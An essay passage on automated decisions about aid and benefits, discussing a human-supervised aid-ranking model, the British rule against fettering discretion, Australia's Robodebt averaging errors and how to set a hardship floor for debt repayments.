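Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, describes a model that ranks households by who should get humanitarian aid first. A person sets the weights, can veto the model's choices and can ask for the reasons behind them. Under Nowak's rule, the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own.

The weights are meant to come from an international survey, in six languages, that asks people to resolve 27 dilemmas about scarce aid. Averaging the answers into a single set of weights could produce a rule that no culture holds, so the model has eight sets and combines them according to who is answering. Somebody still has to choose which weights to use for real households.

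None of this has happened yet. Nowak trained the model on 5.6 million simulated sessions whose answers he had set himself. It passed all sixteen of his checks, though he admits that two were weaker than their titles suggest. The checks show that the model can recover preferences from data like the simulation's, but they don't measure what real people think. Nowak is keeping the seven criteria secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants. That is sensible in an experiment, but it means nobody could use the model to settle values openly before then.

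The rule against rejection protects applicants less than it seems to when there isn't enough aid for everyone. If a charity can help 1,000 households and 5,000 apply, the household ranked 4,800th gets nothing, whether or not the software formally rejects it. An official could move it up, but only if she reads that far down the list. The same is true of a patient near the bottom of the waiting list for a lung transplant.

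A waiver is different because granting one claimant a waiver doesn't leave fewer for others, unless the agency has a fixed budget for waivers. If the software could only waive debts or pass files to an official, no claimant would have to repay until an official had considered her case. Finnish Customs works much like this.

### Rules that shut out the unforeseen

A hardship rule that lists rent, food and medicine may still miss the mother who reported her job late from her son's hospital bedside.

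Common-law countries such as Britain and Australia also limit how rigidly an agency can follow its own policies. If a statute gives officials discretion, they may not "fetter" it by refusing to consider exceptions to a policy. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry could give grants for equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent millions on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy, even though it was precise enough to call a rule, because the ministry was still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

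So a British benefits agency with discretion over waivers could probably apply a fixed hardship threshold to most claimants, but it would have to let an official hear the mother's case and depart from the threshold if her reasons were good enough. Using software that treated the threshold as final would be unlawful, however carefully the agency had chosen the threshold. The legislature can remove the discretion, and with it the duty to consider exceptions, by fixing the threshold in the statute and replacing "may" with "must".

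The willingness to listen helps people with unusual facts. If the agency considered cars when it wrote the policy, the claimant who would have to sell hers has nothing new to say and only disagrees with the policy. The rule against fettering lets the agency hold her to it, so the rule is a weaker obstacle to settling contested values in advance than it first appears.

### One wrong rule, hundreds of thousands of debts

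A bad rule harms everyone it covers, not just the one claimant whose file an official misjudges. The standard example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme whose staff approved many demands without a proper review.

Australian benefits depend on what people earn in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When claimants couldn't supply payslips, the scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose a woman claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while she had no income, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

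In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Sign-off by an official who only checked the arithmetic would not have stopped the demand, because A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. To stop it, she would have needed the payslips and the authority to reject averaging as evidence. At 20 minutes a file, reading 433,000 files takes about 144,000 hours, or 96 officials for a year. Employing them would have cost little compared with A$1.76 billion. But the scheme was supposed to save the work of getting wage records from employers, and without those records the officials would have had little evidence to check.

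Good sign-off could therefore have prevented many of the false debts, but only by abandoning the method. Stopping the method before it started would have been far easier. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. If the department had needed to publish its method and that advice, as Green's approach would probably require, somebody could have tested the calculation on a person who worked for half the year.

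Robodebt's senior officials made a value judgement about who should bear the risk of error before the system ran, and they made it without asking the public. They chose to treat an average as enough evidence of a debt and to make claimants prove otherwise. The case for settling values in advance depends heavily on the openness and testing that Robodebt lacked. An agency could also limit the damage by applying a new rule to 500 claimants before the other 9,500, and delaying collection until it has reviewed the results.

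### What could a rule say about "undue hardship"?

The benefits agency could set a floor, an amount each household must have left after rent, bills and repayments. It doesn't need a score like the one for lungs, because it isn't choosing between claimants. If the floor is €450 a month and the claimant who owes €1,800 has €500 left after rent and bills, repaying €100 a month would take her below it. She would pay €50 a month for 36 months instead of €100 for 18.

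If the law allows partial waivers, the agency could write off any debt that remains after three years. Someone with €470 left would repay €20 a month, or €720 in total, and the agency would waive the other €1,080. A claimant would then not lose her whole waiver because of one euro of extra income.

Informed people will disagree about whether €450 is the right floor, but the agency can show them the consequences of each choice, as the transplant network did with nautical miles. If 3,000 claimants' repayments depend on the floor, raising it by €10 costs up to €360 per claimant over three years, or €1.08 million altogether. Legislators can then debate whether €10 a month for those households is worth that much.

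The same approach works for some questions that look harder. The legislature could decide that a car is a necessary expense for anyone who starts or finishes work when no buses are running. People who consider cars a luxury will still disagree, but they will know which legislators to vote against. Software could apply all these rules if the records of income, rent and working hours are accurate.

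An official would still have to deal with whatever the rules leave out. One claimant might have a bus to work but be afraid to take it because someone attacked her at the stop. Another might have €600 left each month but send half of it to a sister fleeing a violent husband. The official has to decide whether each reason is good enough to depart from the rule, and nobody has made that value judgement in advance.

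She would make the rule pointless if she accepted every claimant's reason for keeping a car. She would then be replacing the legislature's answer with her own, as Tschiatschek and colleagues feared. But if she accepts none, she has fettered her discretion. The agency can give her examples of good and bad reasons, and publish her decisions without names so that claimants and legislators can object to them. When the same reason keeps coming up, the legislature can decide whether to add it to the rule.
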